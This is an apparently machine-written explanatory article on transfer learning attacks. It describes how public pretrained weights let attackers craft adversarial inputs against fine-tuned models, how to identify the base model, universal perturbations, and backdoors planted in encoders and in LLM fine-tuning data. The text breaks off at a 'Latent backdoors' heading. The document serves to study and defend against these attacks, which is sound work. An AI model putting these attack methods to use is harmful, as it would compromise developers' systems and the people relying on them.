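# Transfer Learning Attacks on AI Models

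## What is transfer learning, and where can an attacker intervene?

Transfer learning is the practice of building an AI model from an existing one. A laboratory trains a model on a large body of general data. A developer (a person or firm that wants a model for a narrower job) then trains it further on a much smaller dataset and deploys the result. Image classifiers, programming assistants and software agents are often built this way. A transfer learning attack exploits what passes from the old model to the new one, which can be the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the internal representations those weights produce, or the training data. An attacker can use any of these to cause failures in the developer's task. For example, a face recognition system might admit a stranger, or a chatbot might give harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears.

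Researchers call the general, expensive stage pretraining and the narrower stage fine-tuning. The maker of a pretrained model releases it for others to fine-tune for a new job, called the downstream task. Older papers call the pretrained model the "teacher" and the fine-tuned model the "student".

Transfer learning greatly reduces the data and computation a developer needs. Training Google's InceptionV3, an image model with 48 layers, from scratch took two weeks on eight graphics processors and about 1.28 million labelled images. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) built a model to recognise 65 public figures by starting from VGG-Face, which had been trained on 2.6 million images to recognise 2,622 people. With only ten images of each public figure, their model reached 93.47% accuracy. A network of the same design, trained on the same images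 from random starting weights, did little better than guessing, which would be right about 1.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues had removed from their dataset the 18 celebrities VGG-Face already knew, so the accuracy did not come from faces it had memorised.

Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, explain the gain by the fact that pretrained weights are much closer to a good solution for the new task than random weights are, so training has to change them less. This closeness can also help an attacker, because if fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, anyone who knows the pretrained model knows a good deal about the fine-tuned one.

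### Ways of adapting a pretrained model

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. The earlier layers form an encoder, which turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, its representation. The last layer or layers turn that list into an answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, write this as h(x) = f(g(x)), where g is the encoder and f is the small classifier on top. In the cases they study, the developer mainly trains f and leaves g unchanged or nearly unchanged.

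How much of the network to retrain is the developer's choice. For a network of N layers, Wang and colleagues copy the first N − 1 and add a new last layer with one output for each class in the downstream task. They then freeze the first K layers, which means that training leaves those weights alone. If K equals N − 1, only the new last layer learns anything. A smaller K frees some of the deeper layers as well, and K = 0 is full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. Wang and colleagues tried all three on four tasks, with these accuracies (the brackets give the number of copied layers out of the total):

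| Downstream task | Only the last layer trained | Some layers frozen | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16) | 75.85% |
| Irises | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16) | 81.72% |
| Traffic signs | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16) | 94.39% |
| Flowers | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50) | 95.59% |

Freezing nearly all of the pretrained model's layers suits a downstream task that resembles the original one, as with faces. The iris result doesn't fit this rule well, because the pretrained model had learned from ordinary photographs. A likely reason is scarce data, since the iris dataset had only about 16 images per person. When Wang and colleagues cut the face dataset from 90 images per person to 50, training only the last layer still gave 97.69% accuracy, but unfreezing two more layers reduced it to 19.1%. Developers with little data so have a strong reason to keep most of the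 pretrained model unchanged, regardless of the effect on security.

Many developers fine-tune a large language model by training an adapter instead of the full model. The most common kind, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights. Adapters are small, separate files that people share openly for others to merge into their own copies of the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies adapter training, full fine-tuning and training on human feedback as fine-tuning because they all update parameters.

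Distillation instead transfers behaviour through data, so the new model need not inherit any weights. The developer runs inputs through an existing model, records its outputs, and trains another model to reproduce them. Papers on distillation also use the terms "teacher" and "student", but their student learns from the teacher's outputs, whereas the student model in Wang and colleagues' work begins as a partial copy of the teacher.

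### Attacks and how researchers measure them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, without changing the model, so that the model gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of black and white stickers on a road sign that mislead a classifier but not a person. The attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

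A backdoor, by contrast, is hidden behaviour in the model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In Rezaei and Liu's example, an attacker adds photographs of a man named John in a particular hat to the training data of a face recognition system, and the finished model then labels anyone in that hat as John. It works normally on bare-headed people. Triggers for language models have become more varied than a single odd word. Li and colleagues list long text templates, topics, a switch of language and even vectors inserted directly into the model's input layer, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern rather than a fixed string.

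Poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data, as the attacker did with John's photographs. It is one way to install a backdoor. Another is to edit the weights directly, which NIST calls "model poisoning". An attacker may also poison data without a trigger, simply to make a model worse. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. Fine-tuning can also do damage without a trigger. Li and colleagues use "safety alignment drift" for a marked departure from a model's original safety policy after further training, whether the model begins to answer harmful requests or to refuse harmless ones.

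Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier F, a function T that adds the trigger, and a target class t, the definition that Zhang and colleagues use amounts to

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big(F(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\big),$$

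where y is the true class of the input x. The condition after the bar leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. Suppose a test set has 100 images, 20 of them of dogs, and the attacker wants every image with the trigger to come out as "dog". The model answers "dog" for all 20 dogs and for 40 of the other 80 images. The ASR is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Had the dogs stayed in the count, it would have been 60 out of 100. Worse, a faultless model with no backdoor at all would have scored 20%, merely for recognising dogs. *BITE* (2022), a study of backdoors in text classifiers, applies the same exclusion.

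Even when the trigger is added to images of a single class, a model that has learned only from correct labels can have an attack success rate (ASR) above zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that such a model classified trucks as deer 0.1% of the time and dogs as cats 6.1% of the time. The second rate is higher because models confuse dogs with cats anyway. An ASR of 6% would therefore indicate a real but weak attack on trucks, but it would not be evidence of an attack on dogs.

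High accuracy on ordinary images is no evidence that a model is safe. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the training images in the target class. The resulting model classified 85.04% of ordinary images correctly, but it also assigned images with the trigger to the target class 92.21% of the time. A developer who tested only ordinary images would have had no reason to suspect the model. For adversarial examples, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of a starting image and a target image and measured how often the attack produced the target's label. For untargeted attacks, any wrong label counted as a success, so those success rates are higher and not directly comparable with the targeted ones.

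### Where the attacker stands

An attacker can read a public pretrained model, tamper with a model before the developer obtains it, or supply data for later training. These positions differ greatly in what the attacker knows and controls, and in what the developer could do about the attack.

An attacker can download and study the same public weights as the developer without access to anyone's systems, and later controls only the inputs sent to the finished product. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every weight of the pretrained model but none of the fine-tuned model's, has not seen the fine-tuned model's training data, and can query it only a few times, perhaps once. In their basic setting, the attacker also knows which pretrained model the developer used and which layers stayed frozen, details that official tutorials often reveal. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer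 Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows even less, with only the public model and no information about the downstream classes or the training. Security researchers call such cases grey-box because the attacker knows less than a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the target, but more than a black-box attacker, who can at most send it queries.

Public pretrained weights are very useful to someone attacking a model fine-tuned from them. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes tests on 352 models fine-tuned from 21 families of pretrained models, using four fine-tuning techniques and four datasets. In these tests, access to the pretrained weights was about as useful for making adversarial examples as all the other information about the target combined. Keeping the fine-tuned model secret therefore hides less from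 an attacker than it might seem.

A transfer learning attack relies on what the target model inherited from a pretrained model. This is easy to confuse with an older finding, that adversarial examples often carry over between models trained separately. As NIST describes it, an attacker who cannot see inside the target trains a substitute, makes adversarial examples for the substitute, and sends them to the target. The two models need not share any weights. One explanation is that models trained for the same task learn overlapping boundaries between classes. Wang and colleagues showed that the difference matters by making ordinary adversarial examples against pretrained models and trying them on the models fine-tuned from them. Fewer than 0.3% caused an error in any of the four tasks. The developer had replaced the last layer and its list of classes, so pushing an image across one of the old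 boundaries had little effect. They tested one method on four image models, which is not enough to rule out such carry-over in general. Their own attack works on the representation inside the copied layers, which the developer had kept.

Tampering gives the attacker direct control of the model, but only until its release. Zhang and colleagues describe a dishonest provider who builds a backdoor into an encoder, and an outsider who fine-tunes a backdoor into a clean encoder and uploads the result to a sharing platform such as Hugging Face. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds the possibility that someone alters the weights in storage or in transit. An attacker can also use an adapter instead of a whole model, since users download and merge adapters without having seen how they were trained. The attacker knows the released weights exactly but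 knows little about how the developer will fine-tune the model. The developer chooses the data, the frozen layers and the length of training, any of which might weaken the backdoor. The attacker also needs a way to get the trigger into the deployed model's inputs.

An attacker who supplies data needs much less knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attacker slips a limited number of poisoned examples into the developer's dataset without knowing the pretrained model's design or weights. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that an attacker can do this without breaking in, by putting the material on web pages and waiting for a crawler to collect it. Li and colleagues find that research on attacks against language model fine-tuning most often assumes that the attacker can add poisoned examples to the dataset. They also describe an attacker who is a customer of a company that sells fine-tuning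 as a service. That attacker chooses the entire dataset and starts the training, but sees only the model's outputs.

Some attacks involve more than one of these positions. An attacker can poison the pretraining data, which gives the developer a tampered model, and Zhang and colleagues classify the attack that way. They also consider a supplier who provides both the encoder and the dataset and plants the same trigger in each. Cleaning only one may then leave the backdoor working. Separate attackers could also compromise the model and the data independently, using different triggers and targets.

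### OWASP's definition

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists "Transfer Learning Attack" as entry ML07:2023 in its Machine Learning Security Top 10. OWASP (2023) defines it as an attack in which the attacker trains a model on one task and then "fine-tunes it on another ..." to make it misbehave. In OWASP's example, the target is a security firm that verifies identities by face recognition. The attacker trains a model on manipulated images of faces and transfers what it has learned to the firm's system, which then accepts the attacker as a legitimate user.

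The definition fits tampering best, although it has the attacker do the fine-tuning, when the developer usually does it, unaware of the problem. It is a very poor fit for attacks that involve reading a public model, because the attacker trains nothing. The definition leaves out supplying data, although the entry's notes on risk mention an attacker with access to the training dataset. The wording may be loose because OWASP still marks the whole list as a draft.

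A separate guide, OWASP's *Development-time threats*, defines a transfer learning attack more narrowly: someone manipulates a supplied model, and the recipient unknowingly trains it further. This definition identifies the roles correctly, and the guide covers poisoned datasets separately. Neither definition covers an attacker who downloads the same public model as the developer and changes only the inputs.

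## Can a public pretrained model be used to fool models built on it?

A public pretrained model can be used to fool models built on it, most easily when the developer has left most of the pretrained layers unchanged. The attacker uses the public model to work out how to alter an image, then sends the altered image to the fine-tuned model. The attack Wang and colleagues published in 2018 requires one photograph from the class the attacker wants to imitate. Later attacks need no such photograph and no knowledge of the new classes, and some have worked on models in which the developer retrained every layer.

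### Imitating another image's representation

Suppose an attacker wants a face recognition system to take them for a particular employee. They have a photograph of themselves (the source image) and one of the employee (the target image), which need not come from the system's training data. They run the employee's photograph through the public model and record its representation at layer K, the last layer the developer froze. Then they change the pixels of their own photograph, a little at a time, so that its representation at layer K moves towards the recorded one. In symbols, they look for an altered image x′ that solves

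$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert T_K(x') - T_K(x_t)\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x_s) < P,$$

where x_s is the source image, x_t is the target image, T_K(x) is the representation of x at layer K, d measures how visibly the source image has changed, and P is the budget for that change. All of this takes place on the attacker's own computer. The deployed system receives a single query, the finished image.

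Wang and colleagues measured d with DSSIM, a score that is 0 for identical images and rises as the patterns of light and dark among neighbouring pixels diverge. When they limited pixel-by-pixel distance instead, the attack left "tattoo-like" marks on faces. They set the budget for each task by looking at altered images themselves, and chose 0.003 for faces. An untargeted attack works the same way, except that the attacker tries several target images from different classes (five were enough) and keeps the closest match.

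If the match at layer K is exact, the attack can't fail, whatever the developer did to the later layers. Write the fine-tuned model as F(x) = G(T_K(x)), where G stands for everything above layer K. The attacker knows nothing about G. But if T_K(x′) = T_K(x_t), then

$$F(x') = G(T_K(x')) = G(T_K(x_t)) = F(x_t).$$

The later layers receive the same numbers for both images, so they must produce the same output. If the model mistakes the employee in the target image for someone else, it will mistake the attacker for that person too. This argument assumes that information reaches the later layers only through layer K. Some networks, such as ResNet50, have shortcuts that skip layers, but these stay within blocks of layers, so the argument still holds if K marks the end of a block.

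### How close a match is enough

With a small budget, the attacker rarely gets an exact match. How much error the attack can tolerate depends on the developer's last layer. Take the case where the developer trained only that layer. It gives each class j a score w_j · h + b_j, where h is the representation and w_j and b_j are the weights and bias for that class, and the model answers with the highest-scoring class. For the target image, with representation h_t and class t, the margin over another class j is

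$$m_j = (w_t - w_j)\cdot h_t + (b_t - b_j).$$

If the altered image misses the target representation by an error e, so that its representation is h_t + e, the margin changes by (w_t − w_j) · e. That change can't be larger than ‖w_t − w_j‖ ‖e‖. The altered image is therefore certain to get the target's label if

$$\lVert e \rVert < \min_{j \neq t} \frac{m_j}{\lVert w_t - w_j \rVert}.$$

For example, suppose a model uses two features and has no biases. Its score for class A is 3 times the first feature, and its score for class B is 4 times the second. The source image has the representation (4, 1), which scores 12 for A and 4 for B, so the model labels it A. The target image has the representation (1, 3), which scores 3 for A and 12 for B, a margin of 9. The difference between the two sets of weights is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so the model will label any representation within 9/5 = 1.8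 of the target's as B.

Suppose the attacker, within the budget, gets the source image's representation as far as (2, 2). This is 1.41 from the target, inside the safe distance, and scores 6 for A and 8 for B, so the attack succeeds even though the match is far from perfect. At (3, 2), the distance is 2.24 and the scores are 9 and 8, so the attack fails. At (1, 5.5), the distance is even greater, 2.5, but the scores are 3 and 22, and the attack succeeds because the error points away from class A. Being within the safe distance therefore guarantees success but isn't necessary for it.

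Without the developer's weights, the attacker can't calculate how small the gap must be to guarantee success, so they can only make it as small as possible. Other things being equal, a target photograph that the model recognises with confidence helps, because a larger margin tolerates a larger gap. If the developer has retrained several layers above K, those layers may magnify the gap before it reaches the last one. If they can stretch distances by up to a factor of L, the largest gap that guarantees success shrinks by the same factor.

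### The effect of frozen layers

In their basic setting, Wang and colleagues attacked the most accurate fine-tuned model for each of their four tasks.

| Downstream task | Layers frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

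The face result is impressive because many of the random source and target images paired a man with a woman, or people with different skin tones, hair and lighting. A real attacker could pick a target who already looked similar to the source. The flower result, by contrast, is about the same as random guessing among the 102 kinds of flower.

Besides the number of frozen layers, the tasks in the four rows differ in their number of classes and budget, and they use three different pretrained models. Attacks on the same fine-tuned model at different layers give better evidence. On traffic signs, where the developer had frozen ten layers, success peaked at the tenth. It fell at deeper layers because fine-tuning had changed them, so the public model no longer matched them accurately. It also fell at earlier layers, which respond to simple features such as lines and edges, because imitating another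 image's edges requires changing the picture more than the budget allows. On faces, targeted success was at least 88.4% from layer 13 up but only 1.2% at layer 10 and below.

The untargeted iris figure is less informative. Success stayed near 100% whichever layer the researchers attacked, because the model was so sensitive to noise that almost any disturbance caused an error.

Ordinary adversarial examples, aimed at the pretrained model's original classes, almost never worked on these fine-tuned models, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the change of classes. A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a model on one large set of handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 74 images from another set, so the ten classes stayed the same. They then altered test images using only the first model. When fairly large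 alterations were allowed, the fine-tuned model classified 17.53% of the images correctly, while a model trained from scratch on the second set stayed above 80%. Fine-tuning also made models harder to fool when they were attacked directly. With a different pair of digit datasets, it raised accuracy under direct attack from 50.86% to 84.96%, but that test used a quick, one-step attack, and stronger attacks might have narrowed the difference.

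### Identifying the pretrained model

An attacker may not know which public model a system was built on. There are few popular candidates, however, and Wang and colleagues found a way to test them. It works when the developer trained only the last layer. The scores are then

$$S(x) = W\,T_{N-1}(x) + B,$$

where W and B are the last layer's weights and biases and T_{N−1}(x) is the representation that the frozen layers produce. For each candidate, the attacker makes an image whose representation is as close as possible to all zeros. If the guess is right, the first term nearly vanishes and the deployed model returns little more than its biases, which are almost the same for every class. If the guess is wrong, the image means nothing special to the deployed model, which will favour some classes over others as usual.

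The researchers measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every class gets the same score and approaches 1 if one class gets the entire score. They tested seven fine-tuned models, each built on a different public model, against all seven candidates, averaging over ten images per candidate. The right candidate always gave a coefficient of 0.058 or less, and the wrong ones gave at least 0.443. Ordinary photographs gave a median of 0.941. The method even distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3 that had the same design but different weights.

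Checking all seven candidates this way takes 70 queries, far fewer than attacks that rely on queries alone can need. The attacker must see the scores for all classes, so the test would not work on a service that returned only its top answer. It also fails when the developer trained more than the last layer, as with the traffic sign and flower models, where the coefficient was always above 0.839. An attacker with many possible victims can still use that failure to identify which ones will be harder to fool.

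### Models built from official tutorials

To see whether ordinary developers were vulnerable to the attack, Wang and colleagues built models by following the transfer learning tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit and Facebook's PyTorch. They attacked only these models, not any customer's system.

In Google's tutorial, the developer trained only the last layer of InceptionV3 to recognise five kinds of flower, and the sample code offered no other option. The researchers identified the pretrained model correctly, and their targeted attack succeeded 96.5% of the time with a budget of 0.001, a third of what they had allowed for faces. For Microsoft they got 99.4% with a budget of 0.003, but they had switched from the tutorial's recommendation, full fine-tuning of a different model, to the option that trains only the last layer. The Microsoft result is therefore weak evidence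 of the risk to developers who followed the instructions as written.

PyTorch's tutorial built a classifier for ants and bees, either by training only the last layer or by fine-tuning the whole model. The targeted attack succeeded 88.0% of the time against the first version and 87.4% against the second. The second result surprised the researchers because the attack had succeeded only 1.1% of the time against the flower model. They think the tutorial's fine-tuning left the weights almost identical to the public model's, because it made only 25 passes over the data at a low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. The flower model had 150 passes at a rate ten times higher.

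That explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how far the weights had moved. The number of classes probably mattered too. When the only classes are ants and bees, any mistake produces the attacker's target class, but a mistake among 102 kinds of flower usually doesn't. It is therefore fairer to compare the 87.4% with the untargeted flower result of 37.25%. The difference is still large, and the light training could explain it.

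Wang and colleagues also tested defences, including retraining the fine-tuned model to move its representations away from the public model's. A later section covers this method.

### Attacks without a target image

An attacker trying to get past a voice or fingerprint check often has no sample from anyone the system accepts. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) showed that the attacker doesn't need one if the developer has trained only a new last layer. The attacker makes an image that pushes one number in the model's representation extremely high and keeps the others at zero, rather than imitating a real person's representation.

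The trick exploits softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. If only feature i is active, with value a, then the score of each class (leaving out the bias) is its weight for that feature multiplied by a. The ratio between the probabilities of classes 1 and 2 is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(w_{1,i} - w_{2,i})\,a}.$$

Even a tiny difference in the weights decides the prediction if a is large enough. If the weights are 0.03 and 0.02, then with a = 50 the predicted probability of class 1 is only 1.65 times that of the other class. With a = 1,000, the ratio is about 22,000, and the model classifies a face it was never trained on with near-total confidence. The attacker doesn't know which class a given feature favours, so they make one image per feature and try them in turn. The same set of images can be used against every system built on that public model.

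Rezaei and Liu tested this on VGG-Face, with new last layers trained to recognise between 5 and 20 people. With 5 people, the system identified 87.82% of the attack images as one of those people with more than 99% confidence. With 20 people, the figure was 79.16%. In a comparison test, the system also accepted 12.60% of photographs of random strangers at that confidence, so a confidence threshold was already a weak safeguard. Impersonating every person took an average of 48 attempts with 5 people, and 413 in the single run with 20. When the training data was uneven, the people with the most photographs were the easiest to impersonate. Using three new layers instead of one hardly helped, as 85.67% of the attack images still worked, though it became harder to impersonate every person.

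This attack has two weaknesses that the attack on target images doesn't have. It puts no limit on how strange the image looks, so it suits an unattended login better than a checkpoint with a guard. It also depends on feature values far larger than those of real faces. The largest value the researchers saw for a real face was 47.22, but they used a target of 1,000 for their attack images. When they limited the value to 50, the success rate fell to 0.0007%, and at 200 it was 0.27%. A developer could therefore block the published version by rejecting inputs with abnormal representations, although a tight limit would also reject some real faces.

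*Headless Horseman* keeps the alteration small and still needs no information about the new classes. Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) used the pretrained model's original last layer as a stand-in for the developer's own last layer. Suppose the public model was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacker runs the image through it, picks a class that the model ranked highly but not first, and pushes the image towards that class. The image doesn't have to belong to any ImageNet class. The attacker hopes that the features that separate ImageNet classes also matter to the developer's task. Pushing towards likely classes worked better than towards unlikely ones.

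The attack raised the error rate of an image classifier from 22.10% to 66.19%. The classifier was a frozen ImageNet encoder with a last layer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and ships. Random noise of the same size raised the error rate to 44.38%, so only about half of the increase was due to the attack's use of the public model, and the rest was due to the fragility of the fine-tuned model.

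This seems to contradict the 2018 tests, in which ordinary adversarial examples, also based on the pretrained model's original classes, failed. The size of the change probably explains the difference. The method tried in 2018 looks for the smallest alteration that crosses one of the old class boundaries, which has little effect once those boundaries are gone. Abdelkader and colleagues kept altering the input within a fixed limit, which moves the representation much further.

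### One alteration for every image and task

The attacks described so far require a separate calculation for each image or feature. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of small pixel changes that an attacker can add to any image. If it works on the encoder, it may disrupt every model built on that encoder, whatever the task.

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a pattern that maximizes activations in the encoder's early layers, which detect edges and textures that most visual tasks share. They added noise during the search to make the pattern less dependent on the exact state of the public model, and tested the pattern on ten downstream tasks. The method (PAP) uses images from the pretraining dataset, so it better suits an attacker with what *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) calls full upstream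 knowledge, such as the model's provider, than someone who has only downloaded the weights.

AdvEncoder, the method that Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, drops that requirement. The goal is one pattern δ for which

$$f(g(x+\delta)) \neq f(g(x))$$

for as many images x as possible, where g is the public encoder and f is a classifier the attacker has never seen. Simply pushing a representation a long way isn't enough, because it may end up in another part of the same class's region. Even if it crosses a boundary, fine-tuning may move that boundary. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small network to produce patterns that do two things at once: they move the representation far from where it started, and they change the image's fine texture, on which image models rely heavily. The altered images end up bunched together, away from all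 the normal ones. The method can also produce a visible patch that covers 3% of the image, which would be easier to use in the physical world.

The tests covered encoders from 14 training methods, most of which learn without labels, and four downstream datasets. The attacker used their own dataset. The faint pattern's average success rate ranged from 61% to 88% across encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, and from 67% to 83% across those pretrained on ImageNet. The patch averaged over 90% on every ImageNet encoder. The attacks were untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counted as a success. On a ten-class task, a model that gave the same answer to every image would be wrong 90% of the time, so a success rate near 90% means the model's output is worthless. In image search with one encoder, a measure of how well the system retrieved matching traffic signs fell from 93.92% to 11.63% when the query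 carried the patch.

In a direct comparison on six ImageNet encoders, the faint pattern beat every version of PAP. It won narrowly on one encoder (55.87% against 53.56%) and roughly doubled PAP's result on another (61.67% against 30.55%). PAP's performance seems to depend greatly on how the encoder was pretrained. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *Downstream Transfer Attack* that, after full fine-tuning, PAP succeeded 94.74% of the time on models pretrained to fill in missing parts of images, but only 23.02% of the time on models pretrained with DINO, which learns by comparing images.

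### Newer encoders and full fine-tuning

Zheng and colleagues gave up the single shared pattern and returned to altering each image separately. Their targets were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each. The attack makes the tokens of the altered image x′ as unlike those of the original x as it can. It does so by lowering their average cosine similarity at layer k,

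$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \cos\big(f^k(x)_t,\; f^k(x')_t\big),$$

where T is the set of tokens and f^k(x)_t is token t of image x at that layer. A value of 1 means that two tokens point in the same direction. The researchers found that the lower an attack drove this number on the public model, the more often it fooled the fine-tuned one, regardless of the layer. An attacker can thus predict success without touching the target. The weakest layers were early ones in models trained to fill in missing parts, middle ones in DINO models and the last ones in models trained on labels. The attack searches for them automatically.

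The tests covered three pretraining methods, three ways of fine-tuning and ten datasets. The attack's average success rate was 93.11% after full fine-tuning, 95.22% with LoRA and 95.32% with another kind of adapter. These rates count every wrong answer, including those the model would have given without the attack, so they somewhat overstate its effect. The attack also harmed models built for other tasks. For example, the score of a model that labels each region of a picture fell from 48.13 to 15.54.

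In some cases, full fine-tuning protected models much more than the averages suggest. On photographs of house numbers, which look very unlike ImageNet pictures, the attack on DINO models succeeded 78.00% of the time with LoRA but only 37.09% after full fine-tuning. This is consistent with LoRA leaving the original weights in place. Larger models also seemed harder to fool. On four datasets, the attack's success rate averaged 93.07% against a small transformer and 75.25% against a large one. The attack worked least well against an encoder pretrained with adversarial examples, succeeding well below 30% of the time after full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA.

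The 93.11% success rate after full fine-tuning is far higher than the 2018 results on flowers, where even untargeted attacks succeeded only 37.25% of the time. The models, budgets and attack methods all differ, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the gap. The higher rate does show that full fine-tuning is not a defence in itself.

Those transformer attacks were untargeted. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack that lets an attacker make a model give an answer of their choice without knowing the downstream task. The attacker picks a target image, say of a sheep, and trains a network to make small alterations that give any other image the sheep's representation. The unknown classifier should then give the altered image the same label as the sheep. The paper presents this as the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders,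 but Wang and colleagues had used the same principle eight years earlier. The main advance is that a trained network produces the alterations, so the attacker doesn't have to run a new search for each pair of images.

Lei and colleagues tested ten small encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. With the encoder frozen, the average attack success rate ranged from 60.83% to 100%, depending on which datasets the attacker and the developer used. The average was lowest when the attacker used CIFAR-10 and the downstream task was recognising animals in photographs. In that setting, the attack succeeded against one encoder only 21.20% of the time. These rates include images that already belonged to the target class, about a tenth of the total on CIFAR-10.

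The alteration had to be tailored to each image. With one shared pattern instead, average success on the animal task fell from 99.97% to 9.13%. An attacker may not need the exact encoder. Alterations made for one encoder steered eight others between 19.59% and 99.87% of the time, although all of them had the same design and were tested on CIFAR-10. The attack also worked on CLIP, a much larger model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text, with success ranging from 67.67% to 100% across nine combinations of datasets.

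The researchers then let the developer retrain six of the small encoders along with the new classifier. Five of them still gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time on average, and the sixth did so 84.26% of the time. Lei and colleagues explain that an encoder that has already learned useful features changes very little during fine-tuning, which is also how Wang and colleagues explained the PyTorch result. But the downstream task in this test was STL10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, the encoders' pretraining data, so the encoders had little new to learn. A developer whose task was further from the original one would probably change the encoder more, as happened with the flowers and the house numbers, which would make the attacker's copy less accurate.

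## How can a backdoor be planted for a task the attacker does not control?

An attacker who tampers with a pretrained model has to plant the backdoor before knowing what task the model will be used for. An ordinary backdoor ties a trigger to one of the model's labels, which the developer discards along with the last layer when adapting the model to a new task. For example, a backdoor that makes a model read stop signs as speed-limit signs loses its target class once someone retrains the model to recognise flowers. Researchers have avoided this problem by tying the trigger to a representation inside the layers that the developer keeps. The published attacks differ mainly in how much the attacker must know about the downstream task and how precisely the attacker can choose the wrong answer.

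### A backdoor that loses its label

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested how transfer learning affects an ordinary backdoor. They trained a model to recognise three classes of US traffic sign and poisoned its training images so that a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note caused errors. The model classified only 1.3% of the marked signs correctly. To simulate a developer adapting the model to Swedish signs, they then kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the three layers above from scratch on clean images in five new classes.

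The Swedish model classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the square. A Swedish model built from a US model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The square alone therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, and the backdoor accounts for roughly another 11. The effect is real but weak, and the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model gave.

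The US model had groups of neurons that fired only when the square was present, and Gu and colleagues found that the same neurons still fired in the Swedish model. However, the new layers above them were trained on clean images, which did not activate those neurons. Training changes a weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the weights attached to inactive neurons stay close to their random starting values. This would explain why the trigger disrupted the model's answer without pushing it toward a particular answer.

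Amplifying those neurons before release made the attack stronger. A moderate boost reduced accuracy to 45.1% on marked signs and 68.3% on ordinary signs. The strongest boost reduced these to 30.8% and 59.4%. A developer who expected about 73% on ordinary signs might well have noticed the drop to 59.4%.

### Changing the answer for one chosen input

*Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that lets the attacker choose the model's answer, but only for one particular input, such as a certain patient's photograph of a skin lesion. This input is the trigger, replacing a stamp that works on any image. The attacker has the photograph and a reference image showing the desired diagnosis, but knows nothing about the developer's classifier, dataset or fine-tuning method.

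The attacker first makes slightly noisy copies of both images and looks for features whose values stay large and steady across the copies, since a classifier is likely to rely on these. The attacker then finds the weights that can be changed to bring the patient image's values for those features closer to the reference image's, while hardly affecting the reference image's values. The attacker adjusts only those weights and repeats the process until the features stop changing.

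At the best settings, the attack succeeded for 98% of the chosen skin images, 96% of the spoken digits and 97% of the faces, even though the developer had retrained every layer. Accuracy on other inputs in the new tasks fell by no more than 0.6 points. One tampered model could target ten chosen skin images at once, and in 90% of trials it gave all ten the attacker's diagnosis. Ji and colleagues also tampered with one of the three camera models in a steering system. On the chosen scenes, the squared error in the steering angle rose to 0.22, compared with an average of 0.018 for the untampered system.

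Their explanation is that large networks have enough spare capacity to memorise a single case without changing their general behaviour. A test on the face system supports this, with a success rate 28% higher for the full network than for one that had lost half its filters. The attacker's choice of layer also matters. In the speech test, altering early layers did too much damage to other inputs, and fine-tuning tended to undo changes near the output, so a layer in between worked best.

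The attack suits someone who can submit a known file. It is less suited to a door camera, because the pose and lighting of a live face also vary, and the researchers tested the attack's tolerance only with noisy and blurred copies of the chosen input.

### Latent backdoors

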